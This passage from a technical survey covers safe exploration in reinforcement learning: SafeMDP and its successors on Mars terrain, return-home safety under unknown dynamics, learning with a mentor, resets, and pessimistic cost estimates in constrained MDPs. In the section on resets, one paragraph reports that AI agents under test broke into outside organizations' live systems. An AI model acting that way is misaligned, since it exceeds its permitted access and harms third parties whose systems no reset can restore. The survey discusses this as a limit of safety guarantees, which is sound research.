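The agent doesn't know g, so SafeMDP works with confidence intervals from a Gaussian process, which it intersects over time as SafeOpt does. It maintains two nested sets. The larger one, Sₜ, is the certified set. The smaller one, Ŝₜ, contains the certified states that the agent can also enter and leave, and can be called the accessible set. Each round has five steps:

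1. Apply SafeOpt's certification rule, starting from the states in the previous accessible set Ŝₜ₋₁. The certified states form Sₜ.
2. Keep the states in Sₜ that are at most one move away from Ŝₜ₋₁ and have a path back to it through Sₜ. These form Ŝₜ.
3. List the expanders in Ŝₜ, which SafeMDP defines as SafeOpt does.
4. Pick the expander with the widest interval and drive there by the shortest path through certified states.
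5. Measure g at the target and update the model.

The algorithm stops when it has no expanders left or when the widest interval among them is at most ε. It keeps no list of potential maximizers because its purpose is to map the safe region, and it learns only g.

SafeMDP has to travel to each state it wants to measure, whereas SafeOpt can jump straight to its next input. The state with the widest confidence interval may lie on the far side of the accessible set, and the next target may be back where the agent came from. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to long paths between measurements, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers worried that a robot might oscillate between two distant extremes. On the 120 by 70 grid of their Mars test, a rover needs 188 moves to travel between opposite corners, even without a detour.

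### The theorem and its price

SafeMDP's theorem has the same two parts as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements hold:

- g(s) ≥ h at every state the agent visits, including those it only passes through on the way to a target.
- After a finite number of measurements, the accessible set contains all of R*_ε(S₀) and nothing outside R*₀(S₀), the set that an agent with perfect measurements could have explored.

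The first statement follows from SafeOpt's chain of inequalities, which also covers the unmeasured states that a journey may pass through.

The new part of the proof shows that the agent always has a path to its next target. Every state in Ŝₜ has a certified path back to Ŝₜ₋₁, from there to Ŝₜ₋₂, and so on to the seed. By the same reasoning, certified paths lead from the seed to every accessible state. The agent can therefore travel between any two accessible states through the seed, although the shortest path is usually more direct. This requires a connected seed, in which the agent can get from any state to any other without leaving the seed. A single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough.

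The second statement comes with SafeOpt's bound on the number of measurements, with the number of states in R*₀(S₀) replacing N + 1. The bound does not count the moves between measurements, which may take most of the agent's time.

The theorem's main limitation is its assumption that f is deterministic and known to the agent. A return path is a list of actions, each with one known result. If a wheel might slip, or if the agent didn't know where an action led, following the list would no longer guarantee a return. Turchetta and colleagues concede that MDPs do not, in general, have deterministic dynamics, and another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the assumption could be relaxed.

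SafeMDP also inherits SafeOpt's assumptions about g, which are harder to defend in a physical environment. One reviewer objected that the Lipschitz constant is rarely known beforehand and is infinite for many hazards, such as hitting an obstacle. A rover one centimetre from a boulder is safe until the moment they touch. Wachi and Sui's team explicitly excluded hazards of this kind, giving rocks and cliffs as examples.

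### When SafeOpt and SafeMDP allow the same evaluations

In a bandit, one move is enough to enter any state or to return from it. The two extra tests therefore exclude nothing, the certified and accessible sets are identical, and with the same measurements SafeMDP permits exactly the evaluations that SafeOpt permits. (The two may still choose differently, because SafeOpt also considers potential maximizers.)

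SafeOpt's certified set and SafeMDP's accessible set also stay identical with fewer connections between states, as long as the agent can enter and leave every certified state through certified states. Both algorithms start from the same seed. Whenever the two sets are identical, the algorithms certify the same new states in the next round. SafeMDP adds all of these to its accessible set because the agent can enter and leave them, so the sets remain identical.

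SafeMDP can take longer than SafeOpt to admit a cell, because its accessible set grows by only one move per round. If a single high measurement certifies a row of three new cells, SafeOpt may evaluate the farthest one immediately, but SafeMDP admits them one per round, starting with the nearest in the current round. The delay does not permanently exclude any cell.

The difference between the two algorithms therefore depends on the layout of the environment. On flat ground with two-way moves, requiring returnability barely restricts the agent, since it can leave the way it came. The requirement becomes important where moves are one-way.

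### Exploring a crater on Mars

Driving into a crater can be a one-way move, because a rover may not be able to climb back out. Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from a Mars orbiter, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. Each state was a one-metre square, and the simulated rover could move up, down, left or right. It could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the safety threshold allowed only 25° to leave a margin.

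Safety in this test depends on the direction of travel, so Turchetta and colleagues define it for moves rather than squares. They insert an extra state for every action, which the rover passes through on its way to the next square. The safety value of a move is the height of the square it leaves minus the height of the square it enters, and the threshold is −tan 25°, or about −0.47 metres. Driving down a 0.6-metre step has a value of +0.6 and is allowed, but driving back up has a value of −0.6 and is forbidden. The lower square is therefore reachable, but it is returnable only if the rover can find a gentler way out.

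SafeMDP ran for 525 iterations. It explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, went around the crater and never attempted an unsafe move. The comparisons removed one part of the algorithm at a time:

- Without the returnability test, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety test, the rover treated every square as reachable, crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep.
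- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move.

Like the quadrotor flights, these runs don't test the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2. They also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process intervals and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. The kernel's settings needed tuning for exploration to be both safe and reasonably fast. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how anyone could choose those settings for terrain whose heights are unknown, and how strongly safety depended on them.

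In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel had tested a method on the same part of Mars, using a coarser grid. Their method allows for unknown transitions and considers only policies from which the agent can recover with a chosen probability. With that probability set to 0.98, it covered more ground than ordinary exploration, which soon got stuck in a crater. However, it has to solve a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP avoids this by working out which states are safe separately from how to travel between them.

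### Collecting reward inside the certified set

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region even if everything worth having lies close to the start. In 2018, Wachi and colleagues introduced SafeExpOpt-MDP, which has an unknown reward function to maximize as well as an unknown safety function. The algorithm sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones and plans twice. The pessimistic plan treats all uncertain states as unsafe, and the optimistic plan treats them all as safe. If J⁻ and J⁺ are the resulting values, the agent moves to the certified state with the highest

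J⁻ + η·(J⁺ − J⁻),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The difference J⁺ − J⁻ measures how much the agent could gain by learning that uncertain states are safe. With η = 0.5, a state with values of 5 and 9 scores 7 and beats a state with values of 6 and 6.4, which scores 6.2. When further exploration has nothing to offer, the difference is zero and the agent simply collects reward. Optimism affects only where it heads, since every state it enters must still be certified.

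In 100 simulated grid worlds, SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 77% of the reward available to an agent that knew both the safety and reward functions, after exploring 7.4% of the states. SafeMDP earned 70% after exploring 10.6%. Rewards varied widely between worlds, with standard deviations of 18 and 25 percentage points respectively. An agent that knew only the safety function earned 84%, so SafeMDP lost about 14 points by not knowing which states were safe, and SafeExpOpt-MDP recovered about half of that.

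GoOSE, from *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), lets any ordinary algorithm, even one that ignores safety, propose the next state, and checks separately whether that state is safe. If the state is already certified and accessible, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements that could help certify it, until the state is either certified or ruled out. If it is ruled out, the algorithm has to propose another. In the corridor, an agent whose goal lies to the left of cell 1 would never use measurements on cell 3 under GoOSE, but it would under SafeMDP, which tries to expand the certified set in every direction.

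Wachi and Sui proved that an agent using SNO-MDP, the algorithm of *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), ends up with nearly the best safe policy. Neither reward-driven planning nor a good proposal rule guarantees this. SNO-MDP first expands the certified set and then maximizes reward inside it, using optimistic estimates of the reward and pessimistic estimates of safety. An optional shortcut ends the first phase early once the best plan no longer leads towards the edge of the certified set.

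On Mars terrain, SNO-MDP collected more reward than SafeExpOpt-MDP and SafeMDP, and none of the algorithms took an unsafe action. The comparison with SafeMDP, which scored 0.34, is weak evidence of SNO-MDP's performance because SafeMDP isn't designed to maximize reward. These runs also used fixed confidence multipliers, so they share the limitation of the original Mars experiment.

### Safety that changes over time

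Every return path in SafeMDP's proof relies on states staying safe once the agent has certified them. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) drop this assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*. Their example is a solar-powered rover near the lunar south pole, where a sunlit spot may soon be dark. The safety function becomes g(t, s), and the agent must know a second Lipschitz constant, Lₜ, that limits how fast safety can change in a given state.

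A certificate now expires as time passes. Suppose a fresh measurement gives the lower bound of 1.5 at cell 2 of the corridor, and Lₜ is 0.2 per step. The bound at cell 3 starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.3 after one step, 0.1 after two and −0.1 after three. Unless the agent measures again nearby, it can't certify cell 3 as safe from the third step onwards.

To be returnable, a state must therefore let the agent move to a state that will be safe at the next step; safety at the last step is no longer enough. This makes the definition circular, because the accessible set at one time depends on the accessible set at the next. The algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, avoids this by replacing the next accessible set with the states that can already be certified from current data as safe at the next step, assuming the worst change the Lipschitz constants allow. It also takes a measurement at every state it visits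 and plans only one move at a time, because the terrain may change during a long journey.

In 100 random grid worlds, ST-SafeMDP had no failures, while a version that ignored time failed in 36. In a simulation based on five images of a lunar region about a kilometre across, ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions over 200 time steps, compared with 17 for the version that ignored time, but it identified only 24% of the states that were actually safe. Its theorem limits the probability of entering an unsafe state but, unlike SafeMDP's, doesn't guarantee complete exploration. That guarantee is impossible here because the truly safe region may shrink around the agent until no safe move remains.

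### Replacing the Gaussian process

The computing time of Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm by Murali and colleagues, keeps the two-phase plan of SNO-MDP and the tests for reachability and returnability but replaces the Gaussian process with a local average.

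The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, as this average is called, predicts g(s) from the measurements taken within a distance λ of s. In its simplest form it gives them all equal weight. With N such measurements, the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval is

L·λ + (σ/N)·√(1 + N)·√(2·ln(2|S|·√(1 + N)/δ)),

where σ bounds the spread of the noise and |S| is the number of states. The first term allows for the difference between g(s) and its values at neighbouring states, and the second allows for noise. Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05 on a grid of 400 cells. The formula then gives 0.33 for one measurement, 0.14 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, because more data cannot remove the first term.

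The algorithm computes its estimates from a few running sums for each cell and updates only the sums near the latest measurement, so the time per update doesn't depend on how much data the agent has collected. The safety proof again uses SafeOpt's chain of inequalities, but the intervals now require only the Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, not the RKHS norm, which is hard to justify. The remaining 0.08 weakens the guarantee on reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests, the tightest guarantee the proof can give is that the policy's total reward is within 16 of the best, when rewards between 0 and 1 could add up to no more than 100.

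Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

Murali and colleagues conclude that their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, finds nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP. They don't explain the figure, and it can't be a count of different cells. The grid has 1,600 cells, one sixth of them unsafe, so certifying all of the roughly 1,333 safe cells would give only about twice SNO-MDP's total. They also ran SNO-MDP with its shortcut, which deliberately stops expanding the certified set, and with different settings from those in the original work. The number of certified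 states is therefore a poor basis for comparison, and the single violation is weak evidence of how SNO-MDP would do with other settings.

The speedup is easier to accept because it follows from how the estimator works. Murali and colleagues say the estimator also needs more iterations, because its wider intervals make the certified set grow more slowly. For a real rover, each extra iteration means another drive and measurement, while the estimator saved about 50 seconds of computation in this test.

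## Unknown dynamics and irreversible actions

SafeMDP can plan a way back because it is given a model of where every action leads. A choice between two unlabelled buttons shows what changes without that model. In a bandit, suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent presses either one, sees the reward and presses the better button from then on, so a wrong first guess loses only one round's reward.

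In an MDP, each button can instead open a door that locks behind the agent. One door leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a state with a reward of 0 forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

The usual measure of such losses is regret, the total reward of a reference policy (typically the best one) minus the total reward of the agent. Over T steps, picking the wrong door gives a regret of T − 1. If the agent picks the left door with probability p, its expected regret is p·(T − 1) when the left door is bad and (1 − p)·(T − 1) when the right door is. These add up to T − 1, so one of them must be at least (T − 1)/2. The usual goal in learning theory is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. No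 algorithm can achieve this in both cases, because the agent cannot learn which door is bad before it picks one.

### The assumption that hides traps

Most regret guarantees for MDPs assume that there are no traps, meaning states from which the agent can't reach the best rewards. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) allows a slightly wider class, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The paper notes that regret guarantees are impossible for MDPs in general, since the agent might end up in a trap.

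The assumption remains standard. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a lower limit on the regret of a consistently good learner, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that reaches it. After T steps, the algorithm's regret is K·log T plus smaller terms, where K depends on the MDP. If K were 10, the main term would be about 138 after a million steps, compared with a regret of 500,000 in the example of the two doors.

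Periodic resets also remove traps, because the wrong door then ruins only the rest of the episode. Some analyses avoid the problem by redefining regret to compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent visits. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, since no action there would do better.

Under these assumptions, an algorithm can reasonably try everything. R-max, a well-known example, adds a bonus to the reward of every transition that the agent doesn't yet know well. The bonus draws the agent towards untried actions, including any that lead into a trap.

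### Safety as the ability to return home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them this way. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if every state is reachable from every other, though some authors reserve the word for a stricter condition. Since most real environments aren't ergodic, they require the agent to preserve its ability to return.

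The agent starts from a home state s₀ and explores with an outbound policy. At a random time τ, an operator recalls it. The outbound policy is safe if some return policy then brings the agent home with at least a chosen probability q, the safety level:

E[ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from s_τ under the return policy) ] ≥ q.

The expectation covers two things: the state s_τ in which the recall finds the agent, and the MDP itself. The agent has a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs that it considers possible, and q is an average over that belief. (Moldovan and Abbeel write the safety level as δ, whereas SafeOpt's δ is a probability of failure. Their δ = 0.98 therefore corresponds to δ = 0.02 in SafeOpt.)

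This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in two ways. First, a policy that always gets home in 98% of the possible MDPs and never does in the other 2% has a safety level of 0.98. If the real environment is among the 2%, the agent never gets home. SafeOpt's δ applies to every safety function that meets the theorem's assumptions. Second, the safety level applies to only one plan at a time. The agent replans after every step, and each new plan may add another 2% risk, so the total risk builds up as it does under a per-round limit in a bandit.

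### Why simpler definitions fail

Moldovan and Abbeel use small counterexamples to show why they need such a complicated definition. A list of safe states, like SafeMDP's, works when every action has one fixed result but fails when results are random. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of trapping the agent each time. An agent that takes it once has a 90% chance of getting home, but one that takes it ten times has only about a 35% chance. Both agents visit the same state and take the same action there, so no list of states or actions can separate the safe policy from the unsafe one.

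The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across the agent's whole belief, because the agent may not be able to find the way back even if every possible MDP contains one. In one of the counterexamples, the agent can enter a state with an upper and a lower exit. It considers two MDPs equally likely, one where the upper exit leads home and one where the lower exit does. A way home exists in both, but if a wrong choice is final, the agent has only a 50% chance of finding it.

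The agent also can't just plan with the average of the possible MDPs, because the average represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, as aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. Suppose a door either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so ten pushes succeed with a probability of 99.9%. The true probability is 50%, because if the first push fails, so will the others.

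### A lower bound that is practical to compute

Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into an MDP. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether some combination of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion combinations. In the MDP, the way home has one stage per clause, and each stage has three states, one for each term of the clause. The agent can leave a state only if that state's term is true. The agent considers all combinations of values equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

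The difficulty arises because one variable can control transitions in many different states. An agent that assumed all transitions were unrelated would avoid this difficulty, but it could learn about an action only by taking it, as with the two doors. Safe exploration needs some connection between what the agent has tried and what it hasn't. SafeOpt gets this connection from its kernel and Lipschitz constant.

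Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. They plan with the average model after all, but add a correction to each action:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′, P is the transition probability in a possible MDP and p is its average over the belief. The correction is zero when the agent knows what the action does and negative otherwise, so it acts as a penalty for epistemic uncertainty.

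The full version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* derives the penalty from the exact error of the average model, Σ E[(P − p)·V], where V is the probability of getting home from s′ in that possible MDP. The agent can't easily compute V, but V lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, V is 1 wherever P is below its average p and 0 wherever P is above it, which leaves exactly the sum of the negative parts.

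The theorem in the conference version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* has "max" where it should have "min". The algorithm in that version correctly has "min", as do both the theorem and the algorithm in the full version. The differences P − p add up to zero over all next states, so "max" would give a correction of the same size with the opposite sign, which would reward the agent for uncertainty. For an agent that keeps pushing the door that may never open, the supposed lower bound on its probability of getting through would be 2.

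The correct bound is safe but cautious. In one of the test grids, each square had a height from 1 to 5, and the agent could climb only one level at a time. Moving east left it a way back with probability 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block its return. When an action either always works or never does, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), here 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The lower bound v then satisfies

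v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2·v,

which gives v = 0.6. This matches the experiment, in which the agent moved east at safety levels of 0.6 and below. The method put the risk of failure at 40%, twice its true value.

The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best lower bound, which is an ordinary MDP problem. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the bound above q, which is a CMDP. In the Mars test, Moldovan and Abbeel measured progress by the reduction in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent was about the terrain:

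| Safety level | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

A lower safety level let the rover explore more, but dropping the safety requirement gave the worst result because the rover got stuck. No policy could meet a safety level of 1. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried requiring a safety level of 0.98 in the average model without the penalty, and this did as badly as having no requirement.

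### Certain safety without a known map

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*, do without a belief. They assume that every action has one fixed result f(s, a), which the agent doesn't know, and that similar actions in similar states have similar results:

d(f(s, a), f(s′, a′)) ≤ Lₛ·d(s, s′) + Lₐ·d(a, a′).

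The agent knows the constants Lₛ and Lₐ. It also has a safe seed and knows how to travel between any two states in it. A state is safe if the agent can be sure of returning from it to the seed, and there is no separate safety function.

Every transition the agent observes limits what can happen elsewhere. Suppose a robot moves along a line, its safe seed runs from 0 to 3, and Lₛ = 1. It has seen that the action "step back" takes it from 3 to 2. Position 4 is 1 away from 3, so the same action from there must end within 1 of position 2. Every position in that range, from 1 to 3, is safe, so position 4 is safe too. Once everything up to 4 is certified, position 5 is also safe, because the action from there must end between 0 and 4. Beyond 5, the action might carry the robot past 0, so it needs more observations to go farther.

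The robot takes an untried action only if every result it can't rule out is safe. SafeOpt's reasoning thus carries over to unknown transitions, with uncertainty about where an action leads replacing uncertainty about g. The guarantee holds with certainty instead of high probability, as long as the constants aren't too small and there is no randomness. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method would lose this certainty if it were extended to random transitions or learned the constants along the way. Their definition also counts a state as safe if it damages the robot but still lets it return.

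To explore efficiently, the algorithm picks the action expected to remove the most uncertainty about all transitions per move needed to reach and try it. Bıyık and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots that jump along a line. One could get stuck in mud, and random exploration soon got it stuck. The new algorithm avoided the mud and enlarged the safe set faster than the other safe methods tested. The other robot could end up on a slope too steep to climb back, but its jumps were so short that even random exploration did no harm. None of the methods certified its whole safe region within 600 actions.

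Both tests had only one dimension and began with at most 139 states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and so does the boundary the agent has to explore. The state of a quadrotor, which Bıyık and colleagues use as an example, includes position, orientation and velocity, so this growth is a serious obstacle.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for advice solves the Heaven or Hell problem with a single question. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how many questions an agent needs over T steps. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in the same situation. The agent never learns how risky an action was. Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps minus the agent's.

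To ask less often over time, the agent has to reuse earlier answers. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. This property is called local generalization. It connects familiar situations with new ones, as the Lipschitz constant L does in SafeOpt, but here the agent doesn't need to know L.

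This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a perfect mentor. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions carries a tiny risk, and answers from other sections don't help identify it. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.000025. But an agent that asks in very few sections guesses wrong about 500,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

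The outcome changes if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and so is a finite VC dimension if situations don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of behaviour the class can produce. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With n = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

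That result concerns only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could do without collecting any reward. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to reward in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Their algorithm predicts the mentor's action from the mentor's earlier answers, then checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a state within distance ε of the current one. If so, the agent takes the action; otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the answer. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

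The proof shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor also earns nearly as much reward. Suppose that, over all T steps, the agent has a total risk of 0.01 of making a mistake that takes it somewhere worse than the mentor would have gone. Even if the agent then loses all later reward, the expected loss is only about 0.01·T, or 1% of the maximum. In general, the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret from avoiding catastrophe. For this algorithm, the regret from avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret in reward grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), as does the number of questions. This is slower than T.

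With constants and logarithms left out, the agent would ask at about 3% of a million steps when n = 1, 10% when n = 2 and 53% when n = 10. Reaching 10% when n = 10 would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than linear in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm needs an exact measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists.

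The mentor plays the role of the safe seed, and the agent can only be as safe as the mentor. The theorem also compares the agent's reward with the mentor's, not with the best possible reward. Plaut and colleagues describe earlier work by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. However, that result requires finitely many states and finitely many possible environments.

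### Resets that do not undo the harm

Where no mentor is available, most reinforcement learning relies on resets, and AI safety researchers disagree about what resets imply for safe exploration. Some distinguish exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. Within an episode, an agent trained to maximize reward already has a reason to gather useful information and avoid mistakes that would lower its reward. Designers have to add an incentive for it to try actions that lower its reward in the current episode but improve later ones. On this view, safe exploration means limiting the harm that this incentive causes.

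Others expect the distinction to fade, because people learn without episodes and future AI systems may too. Its defenders reply that it would still matter whether the training objective itself encourages a particular act of exploration. Some also object to the definition, because researchers already use "safe exploration" to mean preventing accidents in the engineering sense, for example by training a self-driving car without a single collision. The example of the two doors suggests that much depends on the reset. A bad trial harms only the current episode if the reset restores everything; otherwise the damage carries over into every later episode, whatever the reason for the trial.

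A reset restores only what its designers built it to restore. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents under test had broken into the live systems of outside organizations. Restarting a test can return the simulator to its saved state and delete the agent's files, but it can't undo a break-in on someone else's server. A guarantee that relies on resets doesn't cover such actions, even if every episode begins from the same simulated state.

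## Pessimistic estimates of cumulative cost in finite decision processes

When a reset does restore everything, the agent no longer needs a safe way back, and its safety depends on the total harm in each episode. A CMDP limits the expected total to a budget d. Treating each policy as a bandit arm would work here too, but only for policies with a few parameters. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the agent can instead estimate the transition probabilities and the cost of each action. This model predicts the total cost of every policy, including those the agent has never run.

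SafeOpt needs a pessimistic estimate of only a single value of g, whereas an agent in a finite decision process needs one for the sum of H costs. Each of those costs depends on the state that earlier actions led to.

### How small transition errors add up

Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and the agent knows these costs exactly, so only the transition probabilities are uncertain. For each state and action, the probabilities of all next states form a row. Let e be the L1 error of a row, the sum of the absolute differences between its estimated and true probabilities. Since the estimated and true probabilities each add up to 1, the estimated row gives some next states a total of e/2 too much probability and others a total of e/2 too little.

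After step h, there are H − h steps left, so the remaining cost lies between 0 and H − h whatever the next state is. Moving a probability of e/2 between next states can therefore change the expected remaining cost by at most (e/2)·(H − h). Replacing the estimated transitions with the true ones, one step at a time, gives the largest possible error in a policy's total cost:

Σₕ (e/2)·(H − h) = e·H(H − 1)/4.

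For H = 100 and e = 0.01, this is 24.75, about a quarter of the highest possible cost. For H = 1, the bandit case, it is 0. Doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the value.

Errors close to this limit can occur. Suppose that at every step the agent has a 0.5% chance of falling into a trap that costs 1 at each later step, and the estimated model puts this chance at zero. The L1 error is only 0.01, but the model predicts a total cost of 0 over 100 steps, while the true expected cost is about 21.

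A pessimistic estimate has to allow for the whole 24.75, so if the budget is 30, every policy with an estimated cost above 5.25 fails the test. A safe policy with a true cost of 10 fails even if the agent has estimated its cost perfectly. Early in learning, when e is much larger, no policy passes. The agent can still run the safe policy only because it knew from the start that this policy was safe.

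Reducing the allowance from 24.75 to 1 requires row errors of about 0.0004. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so this takes about 600 times as much data.

### Playing the safe policy first

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this observation into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The agent starts with a safe policy π⁰ and knows its expected cost c⁰, which must be below the budget. The difference ξ = d − c⁰ is the safety margin. There are S states and A actions, and neither the costs nor the transition probabilities are known. Before each episode, the algorithm takes four steps:

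1. For each state, action and step, it estimates the cost, the reward and the transition probabilities from past episodes. All these estimates share the confidence radius β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of visits so far and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ).
2. It raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)·β, which makes it pessimistic.
3. It computes the total pessimistic cost of π⁰. If this is at or above the halfway point between c⁰ and d, it runs π⁰.
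4. Otherwise, it considers all policies whose total pessimistic cost is within the budget and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

In the second step, one β covers the error in the cost. The remaining HS·β covers the transitions, since each of the S probabilities may be wrong by β and each unit of probability may carry a later cost of up to H. Over a whole episode, this allowance is about four times the limit derived above, because it doesn't account for the cancellation within a row or the shrinking number of steps left. But it is simpler to use, because including the transition uncertainty in the costs makes the fourth step an ordinary CMDP with a known model, which a linear program can solve.

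The safety proof has the same form as SafeOpt's. If all the confidence intervals hold, a policy's true expected cost is at most its pessimistic cost, which is at most d. The intervals hold in every episode simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the safety guarantee does too.

SafeOpt uses neighbouring inputs and the Lipschitz constant to certify that a new input is safe, but OptPess-LP assumes no similarity between states or actions. It can still try an unknown action safely because the budget limits the expected cost, which rises little if the policy takes the action rarely enough, however bad the action turns out to be.

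A test environment in *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) shows how rarely an agent may be able to try unknown actions. It has three states in a circle and two actions. Moving to the next state costs nothing and staying put costs 1. An episode has 6 steps, the budget is 3 and the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and a million episodes, OptPess-LP assigns an untried action a pessimistic cost of about 94, although a whole episode can't cost more than 6. The safe policy's pessimistic cost takes at least 219,000 episodes to fall below 1.8, halfway between its expected cost and the budget. After that, the remaining 1.2 of the budget lets the agent try an unknown action about 1.3% of the time.

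### What "zero violation" means

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has zero violation and a regret of order

(H³/ξ)·√(S³AK),

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes K. The reference for regret is the best policy within the budget. Since the main term grows with √K, a hundred times as many episodes reduce the average regret per episode to a tenth. Earlier algorithms without pessimism had a similar bound on regret, but their bound on the total violation also grew with √K.

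"Zero violation" in these theorems means that the expected cost of each episode's policy is within the budget. As in any CMDP, individual episodes can still cost more. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy tosses a coin at the start, then follows a plan that costs 20 or one that costs nothing. Its expected cost is exactly 10, so it counts as safe, but half of its episodes cost twice the budget. (The probability of a violation within an episode needs a different kind of constraint.)

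The same applies to exploration. If an untried action destroys the robot, an agent that tries it in 1% of episodes can satisfy the theorem and still destroy it. SafeOpt's guarantee, by contrast, covers every input the algorithm evaluates. Applying pessimistic estimates to total cost therefore preserves the logic of the proof but gives a weaker guarantee.

### Why the margin is in the denominator

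A small safety margin slows learning partly because the agent must first confirm from its own data that π⁰ is safe, which requires the pessimistic allowance to fall to half the margin. The allowance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the margin quadruples the wait. For margins below 1, Liu and colleagues bound the wait by roughly H⁴S³A/ξ² episodes.

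The margin also matters after the wait. The best policy often spends the whole budget, so its pessimistic cost is d + w, where w is the remaining allowance, and it fails the test. To find out how much reward this loses, the proof considers a mixture that follows the best policy with probability q and π⁰ otherwise. The pessimistic cost of π⁰ is by now at most d − ξ/2. The mixture stays within the budget if

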